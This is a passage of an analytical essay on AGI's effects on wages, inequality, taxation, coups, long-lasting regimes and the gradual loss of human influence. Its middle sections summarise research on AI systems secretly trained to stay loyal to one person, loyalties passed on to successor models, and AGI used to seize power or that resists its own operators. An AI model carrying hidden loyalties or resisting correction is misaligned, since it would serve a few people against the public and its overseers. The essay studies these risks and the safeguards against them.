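Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a labour share near zero is an extreme case. People stop adding machines when the return no longer covers depreciation and the 3% to 5% a year that savers want for waiting. Rapid progress makes equipment obsolete sooner, which raises depreciation, so the share going to capital might settle at 60% or 70%. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, capital earns 50% a year and loses 10% to depreciation, and savers want 4%. Depreciation would have to reach 46% to stop growth, which is very high for a factory but conceivable for a chip that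 becomes outdated within two years.

Albrecht is less convincing when he says that labour would be worthless if machines could replace it perfectly. The labour of someone who can do a machine's job is worth as much as the machine's. Her share of income shrinks because the number of machines keeps growing, not because her work becomes useless. Inequality could be severe well before the labour share reaches zero. It would be enough for capital to earn 70% of income and for a few families to own most of that capital.

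Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but doubts the assumptions, especially that humans would go on owning the machines and that governments would respect property claims on any scale. Intent alignment would keep the machines from seizing property against their operators' wishes, but a government could still seize it. Zvi also asks why inequality matters if everyone is rich. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and no ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He is right if the only worry is having enough to live on.

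### Work that people want a human to do

Some people would pay more for a human singer or priest even if a machine could do the job perfectly. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that people will keep preferring human-made content and human connection, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*.

Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could be enough for this reply to hold. In his example, people can get up to ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from human work, and each extra unit of either adds less satisfaction than the last. When there is one unit of each per person, about 9% of spending goes to human work. If the amount of human work stays the same, that share rises to 52% with five units of machine-made goods per person and 99% with ten. People who already have plenty of machine-made goods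 hardly value more of them, so they spend their money on human work, which is still scarce.

The economist Garett Jones goes further and describes a world in which capital becomes as plentiful as air and its owners earn nothing from it. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) presents this as a thought experiment, not a prediction.

But Trammell doubts that his own example describes the future. Other things will stay scarce too, such as beautiful beaches and patented goods. People will keep buying things they never get enough of, including extra years of life. In contests such as wars, each side has reason to spend more whenever the other does. Human work also takes up the customer's time. Someone who goes to a play with human actors gives up an evening of machine-made entertainment that she might enjoy far more, so she might not go even if the ticket were free.

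Current spending is not encouraging either. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP. If labour's share of GDP is 60%, that is about a hundredth of all labour income. Nursing, teaching and childcare would add a lot, but it is unclear how many people would insist on a human in those jobs. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacks a human touch, and most parents probably would not.

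A society could also reserve certain jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs", such as judge and priest, can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Customers would then pay more than a machine would cost, so this would in effect redistribute income through prices.

### Taxes, public ownership and basic income

In the economy that grew from 100 to 2,000, a basic income equal to everybody's former pay would cost 60, or 3% of output, compared with 60% in the original economy. A public fund that owned 5% of all capital and land could cover this, because it would receive 97 of the 1,940 that goes to owners. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income and treating computing as a public resource whose returns everyone shares.

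Trammell and Patel prefer steep, progressive taxes on capital and large inheritances, but capital can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, after one raises its taxes, puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital after about a decade if the return were 5% a year, and in less than a year if it were 100%. Trammell and Patel therefore think that a capital tax would need international agreement, which would be hard to get because a country that refused might soon outgrow the rest.

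Land and minerals can't move, however, and natural resources currently earn about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel reject a tax on them as too small to stop inequality from growing. But 5% of 2,000 is 100, so taxing away three-fifths of that income would replace all former wages. The tax could therefore give everyone a decent living even if inequality kept growing, provided that the economy grows that much and that countries with few resources receive a share.

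The years before that growth are likely to be harder. If wages fell by two-thirds when output had only doubled, making up the lost 40 units would take a fifth of output, on top of existing taxes. Albrecht's best point is that a tax that discourages investment also lowers wages as long as people still need machines to work with, as they would in this period. A flat consumption tax that funded an equal payment to everyone would avoid this because it doesn't penalise saving, but it would do less to spread ownership.

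### The evidence so far

The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

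The 19% is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that AI has destroyed a fifth of these jobs. For example, if employment in less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed ones at about 89.

Economists also disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google attributed the original finding of August 2025 to interest rates, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues had controlled for other economic shocks. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so any decline before then must have had another cause. But the American gap has widened steadily since August 2025, which is harder to attribute to a shock from several years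 earlier.

AI's ability to do work has grown faster than its visible effect on employment. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged how well 41 language models had done tasks from the workers' own fields. The models' work was usable without edits in 60% of cases, at least as good as an average worker's in about 50%, and better in 27%. The success rate fell only slightly with task length, by about seven percentage points for tasks that took a person ten times as long.

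If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to produce usable work on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, which they describe as an upper bound. The tasks all involve text, and the researchers chose ones where a language model had estimated that AI could save at least a tenth of the time. A job also consists of many tasks. If a job required ten of them and success on each were independent, a model with an 88% success rate would complete all ten only 28% of the time, and one with a 97% rate would do so 74% of the time. Somebody would still have to find and fix the failures, and that person's work might well become more valuable, like the dressmaker's cutting and fitting.

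The lack of widespread job losses is only weak evidence about AGI, because wages rise before they collapse in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario. We should therefore expect a healthy labour market at this stage whether or not a collapse is coming. A better warning sign would be falling pay among experienced workers across many occupations, including those where such workers used to be scarce.

### Which best case answers the worry about income

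The minimal best case does not resolve the worry, because even obedient machines would lower the price of an accountant's work. With no savings, she could still do well if new inventions raised wages, land stayed cheap and her skills held their value, but the minimal case ensures none of this.

The shared best case does answer it, and the arithmetic suggests that a much richer world could afford a good living for everyone with a fairly small tax. The accountant would still be far poorer than the families who own the machines, and her children would have little chance of catching up. Whether governments would keep paying people they don't need depends more on power than on economics, and she could defend her income with her vote only in the full best case.

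## A small group using AGI to take and keep power

The accountant's vote protects her income only while the people who control AGI accept the results of elections. In 2023 the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that sooner or later somebody in that position would not. His concern is AGI that works as designed, because some of its operators will want to abolish elections. The argument rests on five premises:

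1. Intent-aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want.
2. Because AGI is far more capable than any person, it gives its operators more power than any existing weapon or surveillance system.
3. The AGI will not resist an operator who abuses this power, and other people may be unable to.
4. New operators take over and old ones change their minds, so in time somebody will abuse it.
5. The result could be human extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

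Premise 2 depends on AGI being powerful and having very few owners. Friederich has in mind systems that make scientific breakthroughs on their own and are controlled by a monopoly or near-monopoly. A system would not make anyone a dictator if it only just met LEAP's definition, cost more than the staff it replaced and was on sale to everyone.

He describes three kinds of catastrophe. Operators could use AGI as a weapon, a dictator could use it to remove every threat to his rule, or a dictator could delegate so much to it that he loses control. The minimal best case rules out mass death and a takeover by machines, but people could still use AGI that obeys them to take over and rule as dictators.

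Friederich thinks abuse is almost certain given enough time, because the risk lasts as long as aligned AGI exists. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were 1% every year, the total chance would reach 63% within a century and more than 99.99% within a thousand years. But if the risk were 10% in the first decade and halved in each decade after that, as courts and auditors learned to control the technology, the total would never exceed 19%. Friederich gives good reasons to expect some risk every year, such as the corrupting effect of power, but they don't rule out a shrinking risk.

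### Why would-be rulers have needed help

When Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, the elected government fled and most of the army declined to fight for it. But officials ignored Kapp's orders, a general strike stopped the city, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

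AGI could remove each of these obstacles. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, AI systems could replace the officials, and a strike would not stop work done by machines. Friederich compares AGI aligned with a political leader to a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the law. Some real police forces come close to this, but their officers may hold back because they have relatives among the protesters or could one day stand trial.

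A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each member of a conspiracy has a 1% chance of exposing it, a conspiracy of ten has a 90% chance of staying secret, and one of 500 has less than a 1% chance. The real difference is probably smaller, because plotters choose people they trust, but a small group would still have a large advantage.

However, a would-be ruler would have to wait until machines had replaced enough people. AGI as LEAP defines it covers only desk work, so it could replace ministry staff long before it replaced soldiers. HLMI also covers physical work, but it would remove the check on the ruler's power only after governments had bought and deployed the machines, and armies usually take years to replace their equipment.

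### Three risk factors for a coup

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought say they think a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to stage a coup in an established democracy. They name three things that would make this more likely.

Three factors could help a small group use AGI to take and keep power. The first is open loyalty to a leader. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might be built to obey a particular person instead of the law. The second is secret loyalty. A developer could train systems that seem to serve the public but would side with him in a crisis, and if those systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access. A few people might have sole use of systems that are much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. These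 factors can combine. For example, the head of a company with exclusive access to the best system could use it to hide a loyalty in the models that the army later buys.

The report describes several routes to power. Plotters could turn a state's own AI-controlled forces against it, or build up enough military strength of their own to overpower it. An elected leader could also dismantle the checks on his power one at a time. This has happened in countries where democracy has declined, but leaders there still need the cooperation of civil servants and judges, many of whom a leader could replace with AI.

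Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let independent teams test for secret loyalties, protect models from tampering, and share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies. They want governments to require all this, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and ensure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. They would also avoid merging AI development into one central project unless other risks make it necessary.

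No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the report has no cases from which to estimate a probability. The people who must adopt the safeguards it proposes are also often the people those safeguards would restrain. This favours adopting them early, because a company head who doesn't yet know whether his firm or a rival will lead has a selfish reason to accept limits on whichever firm does.

### A survey on the centralisation of power

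*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, gives some idea of how seriously experts take the danger. For the study, 272 experts estimated in late 2025 how much harm each of 24 risks from AI would do by 2030. They answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their estimates after reading each other's reasons, a process called the Delphi method.

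Power centralisation was among the five risks with the highest expected severity if governments and companies carried on as usual. It was also one of five risks that the experts gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Only two other risks, dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, were in both groups. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

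These answers do not imply a 10% chance of a coup. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's MIT website, includes in this category any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits, so a very profitable monopoly could count. "Catastrophe" covers both the worldwide collapse of democracy and a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of annual world output. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

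The figure is also an average, which a minority of high answers can raise. If 85 out of 100 experts answered 2% and the other 15 answered 60%, the average would be 10.7%. Even with precautions, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, including AI that works less well for some groups of people than for others. This suggests their estimates were too high in general. The ranking of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages, and power centralisation ranks near the top.

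### Could such a regime last for ever?

Lock-in would make a seizure of power far worse, because people could no longer outlive the regime or overthrow it. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes, 2021) describes lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledged that no in-depth technical report supported it. He could only link to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

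Riedel, Finnveden and Carl Shulman then wrote a detailed version, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022. They begin by pointing out that a computer can store a very detailed record of an institution's goals, keep many copies and repair any that degrade. If each of ten copies had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the institution replaced failed copies every year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10²⁰, provided that no single event could destroy them together.

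They next consider how the institution would apply its goals to new situations. Each generation of judges reads a written constitution differently, but an institution run by AGI could preserve the original system and ask it what the goals require. It could also compare newer systems with the original and reset any whose goals had changed. Human regimes can't do this, since rulers die and their successors often want something else.

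Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could enforce an institution's rules by doing the work of the police and the army, so people could not weaken the institution by refusing to work. If the institution had no serious rival and spread its systems widely enough to survive natural disasters, hardly anything could remove it. They conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up and armed such an institution, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, but they don't claim that this is likely.

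The weakest step is getting the AGI to apply the goals faithfully. Nobody has shown that an AI system can keep the same aims through even a decade of unforeseen change. Assuming intent alignment doesn't solve this, because operators die. If the AGI obeys whoever operates it, a dictator's heir can tell it to hold elections. To make his regime permanent, the dictator would have to build AGI that refuses his heir's orders. That is a different technical problem, and solving it would be risky for him, since the AGI might also refuse him if he changed his mind.

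This is a good reason to doubt claims that such a regime would last millions of years. It is less comforting to the people who live under the dictator and his heirs, because a regime that nobody can remove for eighty years can last their whole lives.

### Rivals, laws and wide access

Several AGI developers of similar strength might keep each other in check, but Friederich doubts that this would be stable. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell when someone has used a nuclear weapon, whereas an attack with AGI might consist of sabotage and manipulation that the attacker could deny.

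The balance of power could also shift quickly. If AGI made research ten times as fast, a developer three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. It would still need time to turn that lead into weapons or factories, and its rivals would try to copy or steal its methods.

Even a stable balance between states would not protect the people inside them. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for about forty years, but this did not make the Soviet government answer to its citizens. A balance within each country would protect citizens more, for example if the army, the courts and parliament each used AGI systems from a different supplier. Rivals may also decide to share power instead of competing for it. The lock-in argument, for example, begins with an agreement among the world's major powers.

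*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), considers two laws that could restrain operators. One would require developers to make their training process public and open to audit, and the other would require them to train AI to value liberal democracy. Both would have to take effect before the people who control training become powerful enough to prevent oversight. The essay concedes that it is far from obvious how anyone would pass or enforce these laws.

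Audits would help most against secret loyalties. If three teams each had a 60% chance of finding one, and their methods were independent, at least one team would find it 94% of the time. If all three used the same method, they would tend to miss the same things, and the figure could be close to 60%. But if a president openly ordered the army's AI systems to obey him and ignore the courts, an audit would have nothing to uncover and couldn't stop him.

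Giving everybody access to AGI would prevent a monopoly, but it would also arm people who want to do harm. If five operators each had a 1% chance a year of abusing AGI catastrophically, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 5%. If a million people had the same tools and only one in 100,000 tried to cause a disaster each year, there would be about ten attempts a year. Wide access might still be better if society could survive the attempts and could not reverse a dictatorship, but it would be worse if a single successful attempt could release a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions.

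*On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* lists terrorism, coups and permanent dictatorship as risks that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Its author would rather pause frontier AI and treats other strategies as contingency plans. Wide access to AI might spread less power than it seems to, because a citizen who can run one copy of a system would have far less power than a company that can run ten million. Sharing the strongest systems with a limited number of independent bodies, such as legislatures, courts and opposition parties, looks like a better compromise, because it creates rivals without giving everyone access.

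### AGI that can refuse its operators

Friederich doesn't think any of the measures he considers would be enough if AGI remained intent-aligned. Even if the law allowed only elected leaders to use the most powerful systems, those systems would not resist a leader who broke the rules. He therefore proposes that democracies stop aiming for intent alignment and instead develop AGI as an "intergenerational social project", with systems that serve human welfare, respect rights and resist capture by any individual.

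He calls this symbiosis because systems that resist capture would probably need some goals of their own, which people would accommodate in return for the systems' help. Some of these goals might be odd, such as a preference for certain kinds of art. He compares the arrangement to a constitutional court and to academia, where norms such as organised scepticism make it harder for a rich patron to dictate results. Private companies could still own the systems and profit from them under public supervision, as some do with power grids.

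The obvious difficulty is deciding who chooses the goals. *By Strong Default* points out that a small group would still control the training even if the finished system answered to nobody. The system would also have to refuse any attempt to change its commitment to democracy, so nobody could correct that commitment if its developers had got it slightly wrong. Symbiosis is therefore a kind of lock-in too. AGI that protects a constitution from every future president resembles AGI that protects a dictator's plans from his heir. The important difference is whether citizens can legitimately amend what it protects.

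Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest a narrower alternative, which is to build AGI that obeys its operators in nearly everything but won't help anyone seize power. This gives up much less human control and restores something like the soldier's ability to refuse. But it isn't always clear who is seizing power. In 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament, the Constitutional Court ruled that he had acted unconstitutionally, and parliament declared him removed from office. Each side accused the other of a coup, and the army eventually shelled the parliament building on Yeltsin's behalf. AI-controlled forces would have had to obey one side or stay out of the conflict, and either choice could have decided the outcome. A rule that works in clear cases would still be valuable, because many attempted coups are clear.

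Another problem with Friederich's strategy is that it involves a race. Ideally, democracies would build AGI before other states did, then offer access to countries that adopted democratic norms. He recognised that racing makes it more likely that somebody builds misaligned AGI by accident. Some months after writing the argument, he said he had come to think development may have to slow down radically for the transition to go well. Slowing down fits his argument better than racing, since courts and auditors need time to bring the yearly risk down. But if only the democracies slowed down, they might lose their influence over how AGI develops, which was why he had wanted them to be fast.

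### What the full best case assumes

The full best case includes accountability, which removes nearly all of the danger described above. The danger remains in the shared best case, because a dictator with a rich economy can afford to pay the accountant's allowance for life.

It is reasonable to assume that AGI's operators will be accountable in order to study a separate problem, such as whether people would find a purpose in a world that doesn't need their work. But solving intent alignment would not make the operators accountable, because it only makes an AI try to do what they want. Anyone who expects the full best case therefore needs another reason to expect accountability, such as AI that refuses to help with coups or courts that can cut off an operator's computing power.

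## People losing influence although nobody seizes power

A society could also lose accountable government without a coup, through many small decisions that each seem sensible. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose nearly all their influence this way, even if no person or machine tried to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly give people things they want. First, people steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. Second, the systems need people to run them, so a government that lets its workers starve soon runs short of taxes and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has been without it.

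People have influence over institutions partly because institutions need their work, and AI would remove that need. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut a rival that doesn't, and ministries and film studios would be under similar pressure. As people do less of the work, they would have less say in how it is done. AI would also make existing faults worse. For example, websites that earn money by keeping people scrolling would get better at it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and leave people unable to control resources or even feed themselves.

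If fifty such replacements each left voters with 97% of the influence they had before, voters would end up with about 22% of their original influence, even though no single replacement would look like the end of democracy. This assumes that voters never regain any influence, and much of the dispute is about whether they would.

### A state that can run without its people

In 2030, a hypothetical democracy of ten million people gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. By 2060 hardly anyone earns a wage, and five AI companies pay 80% of the state's revenue, or 16% each. Machines guard the borders and police the streets. AI systems assess benefits, draft laws and advise judges. Elections are free, and everyone receives a comfortable allowance, including the accountant from the earlier sections.

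One of the companies then wants to build data centres that would double the price of household electricity. Most voters object and elect a party that promises to stop it. The company threatens to move abroad, which would cut the state's revenue by 16%. In 2030 voters could have made a similar threat, because a general strike would have cut tax receipts within weeks. Ministers would also have needed thousands of officials to carry out an unpopular plan. In 2060 a strike costs the government nothing. The new ministers calculate what they would lose if the company left and give way, as does the next government.

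Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to stop relying on people for taxes, for security, and for writing and applying the law. They think voting would continue but count for less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents a similar scenario set around 2049, in which elections take place and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. The scenario is not evidence that representatives would stop disagreeing with the algorithms.

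The voters of 2060 can still dismiss ministers, march, publish and sue. They can even elect a parliament that nationalises the data centres, and the police machines would enforce its decision if they obey the law. But voters can no longer make life hard for a government that ignores them between elections. They also find it harder to judge what the government is doing, since they need AI to explain a 9,000-page budget that AI wrote.

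The example relies heavily on the company's threat to leave. Data centres and power stations are expensive to move, and a state that has land and electricity can bargain too. States can also agree not to undercut one another. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax on large companies' profits, although the G7 countries agreed in 2025 to exempt American companies from the tax's main provisions.

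### How a loss in one area could spread

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another. Voters who have little influence over the state can't make it regulate companies. Rich companies can pay for news and entertainment that favour them, and these affect what voters ask for.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes culture as the starting point because it is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is the claim that recommendation algorithms on social media have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. An experiment around the 2020 American election gives reason to doubt this. Researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. Over three months, these users spent less time on the sites, but their political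 attitudes did not measurably change. A slower effect on a whole society is still possible.

People could also use their influence to keep it. An accountable government can protect people's incomes, and people with money and good information can keep a government accountable. Most rich democracies start in this position, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence anyway, because competition rewards whoever hands over more work to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. People who were losing their jobs and influence might well interrupt that progress by voting or rioting while they still could.

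### If every AI obeys its operator

Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from what people want even if each AI follows its specification exactly. Fishing crews can all obey their owners and still deplete the fish stock, because no owner gains by stopping alone. Similarly, an AI that obeys a company will pursue the company's profit even if that harms voters.

Tom Davidson, who also worked on the report about AI-enabled coups, gives the main reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everybody would. Income that no longer goes to wages goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and aligned AI can invest it for them. A few dozen people lead the most important states and AI companies. If alignment works, each of them will have truthful advisers to warn them of what is coming, so it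 is hard to see why they would compete until none of them had any power. He guesses that all humans losing influence despite alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Leaders could lose influence too, for two reasons. First, they may understand the danger and be unable to resist it. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI run his domain afterwards. If that bargain gives him an advantage now, rivals who refuse it will fall behind. Second, a ministry's AI may serve the ministry rather than the minister, much as British tax officials collect revenue in the king's name although he has no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it.

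The king is a poor example, however, because English monarchs noticed that they were losing power. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. Their power also went to other people, which is the outcome Davidson expects.

If AI is intent-aligned, there is a fairly strong case that most people could lose influence, but a much weaker case that everyone would. The accountant may not care about the difference, since she loses her influence either way. This loss of influence could happen in both the minimal and the shared best case. The full best case rules it out only if leaders stay accountable, and a society whose leaders are accountable when AGI arrives could lose that accountability through the same process.

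Davidson suggests that many problems of oversight would disappear if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. The accountant's system could read the 9,000 pages and alert her to the provision on page 6,112 that doubles her electricity bill. She would be better informed, but the system would not give her anything to withhold from the government.

She might not choose the best adviser, either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users rated such conversations higher than others. Although the study measures harm to individuals rather than to democracy, it suggests that companies competing for good ratings could make AI advisers worse at protecting their users' interests.

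Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily a loss, because people are often selfish and badly informed, and it could be a grave mistake not to let a wiser aligned system decide. Whether it is a loss depends on whether people can change their minds later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have, on a scale from 0 to 1, from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A patient under anaesthetic scores 0 for three hours and then wakes up, but a population that has forgotten how to run its power grid may never regain its influence.

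### Is AGI like oil?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the history of resource-rich states. They think AGI is more like oil than the steam engine, because it needs enormous capital, few people will control it, and it brings in money without the help of the general population. Investing in people would then no longer be profitable. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a state that doesn't need skilled taxpayers has little financial reason to fund schools.

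Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces. But a country may depend on oil because bad government has prevented other industries from growing. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. In their 2011 study, countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some results suggested the opposite.

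Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen re-examined those data in 2014. They found that oil had hindered moves to democracy only since the 1970s, when many governments took over oilfields from foreign companies and began to collect most of the profits. If they are right, the harm comes from money that reaches the government directly. That would be a problem for plans to support people with taxes on AI, because the money that paid the accountant's allowance would also make the government independent of her. Giving people shares in the machines might be safer, since the government would then have to tax their dividends.

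Oil wealth doesn't determine how rulers treat people. Drago and Laine show this with a comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. *Position* (2026), which recommends taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, is therefore wrong to include Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

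Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which made Oman's ruler share the wealth. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a state with AI surveillance and armed drones. But Oman shows that people can receive good healthcare from a ruler they can't remove, as the accountant does in the shared best case.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when companies found oil there in 1969, and it now has a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is good news for today's democracies, but oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. Nearly all the rest depends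 on people who work, so we can't learn from Norway what happens to a democracy that no longer needs workers.

Kuwait comes closer. Oil provides about 90% of government revenue, and the state employs most working citizens. Kuwait had an elected parliament for decades that could question ministers and block laws, until the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years. But Kuwait was never a full democracy, because the emir always appointed the government.

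AGI could make a government less dependent on its people than oil does, because it wouldn't run out and could replace soldiers and judges. But oil is profitable because it is scarce. If twenty companies sold equally good AI, competition would push its price towards the cost of running it, and most of the gains would go to customers. A government would then have no single pool of money to live on, although it still wouldn't rely on people's work.

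Drago and Laine expect competition between states to wear down even well-meaning governments. They use a model by McInnes and colleagues in which states can keep only the institutions that help them compete with rivals. Because bronze was scarce, Bronze Age armies relied on a small elite in chariots, which concentrated power. Power spread when iron, which was more plentiful, made it possible to arm much of the population. AI-controlled weapons could concentrate power again.

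How quickly this would happen depends on how much generous allowances slow growth. If one country grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, and another paid generous allowances and grew by 17%, the first would pull ahead by about 19% in twenty years and 53% in fifty. A gap of 19% probably wouldn't force a country to abandon its pensions, especially if it had allies, but no country can ignore a gap that keeps growing. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a future in which AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls it a tail risk, whereas Drago and Laine treat something like it as the default. The evidence from oil fits Carvalho's view better, at least for countries that are already democratic.

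### Soldiers, revolts and the vote

Rulers have sometimes shared power when they most needed or feared their people, as we would expect if that need or fear is what gives people influence. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. Britain widened its electorate in 1832 after rural riots. In 1918, after four years of total war, it gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30.

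War also changed taxation. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries and found that those that raised mass armies taxed the rich much more heavily than those that didn't. Extending the vote had little effect on its own. They think mass armies led to higher taxes on the rich because people considered it unfair to conscript poor men without also taking more of rich men's money. This only partly supports Drago and Laine, because people also had to be persuaded that the taxes were fair.

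Being needed as soldiers or workers has often helped people win political rights, but it has been neither necessary nor sufficient. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it needed no female soldiers and faced no revolution. Prussia conscripted men for a century while giving the votes of the rich more weight. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, but southern states still kept most of their Black citizens from voting until 1965. The Soviet Union needed millions of soldiers and workers and gave them no real vote.

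When the need for conscripts declined, people kept their voting rights. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote. Taxes on the rich did fall, however, with the top rate of American income tax going from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. This had other causes too, including a change in economic opinion, but the pattern is what one would expect if rights last longer than the bargaining power that helped to win them. Similarly, by 2060 the accountant could have the same vote as her grandmother but a smaller allowance.

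### Pensioners

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep influence without working. Since 2011 British governments have aimed to raise the state pension each year by whichever is highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. From 2016 to 2020 they did this while freezing most working-age benefits. If economic usefulness decided who gets public money, the government would have favoured the people who worked. Pensioners did better, probably because they vote in large numbers and most people think they deserve their pensions.

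But workers tolerate the cost of pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. In the hypothetical state of 2060, AI companies pay for nearly everyone, and their owners have no such reason to be generous. Pensioners today also share interests with voters who could strike on their behalf.

### Can people wait and see?

Davidson thinks societies can deal with much of this as it appears. A coup might be over before anyone could respond, but gradual changes give people time to understand them, and aligned AI could help them respond. One objection is that people would be losing the means to respond in the meantime. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if they know what to watch for and act while the state still needs them.

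Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If that share doubled every decade, it would reach 92% after thirty years, leaving time for six or seven elections. This measure is incomplete, since Norway gets 30% of its revenue from oil without harm to its democracy. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several things at once, such as how many important company decisions AI makes, how much of popular culture it produces, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow.

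Measuring how often voters get what they want would be more direct. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that average citizens had little influence independent of the rich and of organised interest groups. Later researchers, using the same data, found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that the rich got their way on 53% of the rest. Repeating this count every few years could test the theory. If the figure climbed from 53% towards 80% as machines took over the work, voters would have a clear warning and probably still enough power to act on it.

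## Purpose when nothing needs human effort

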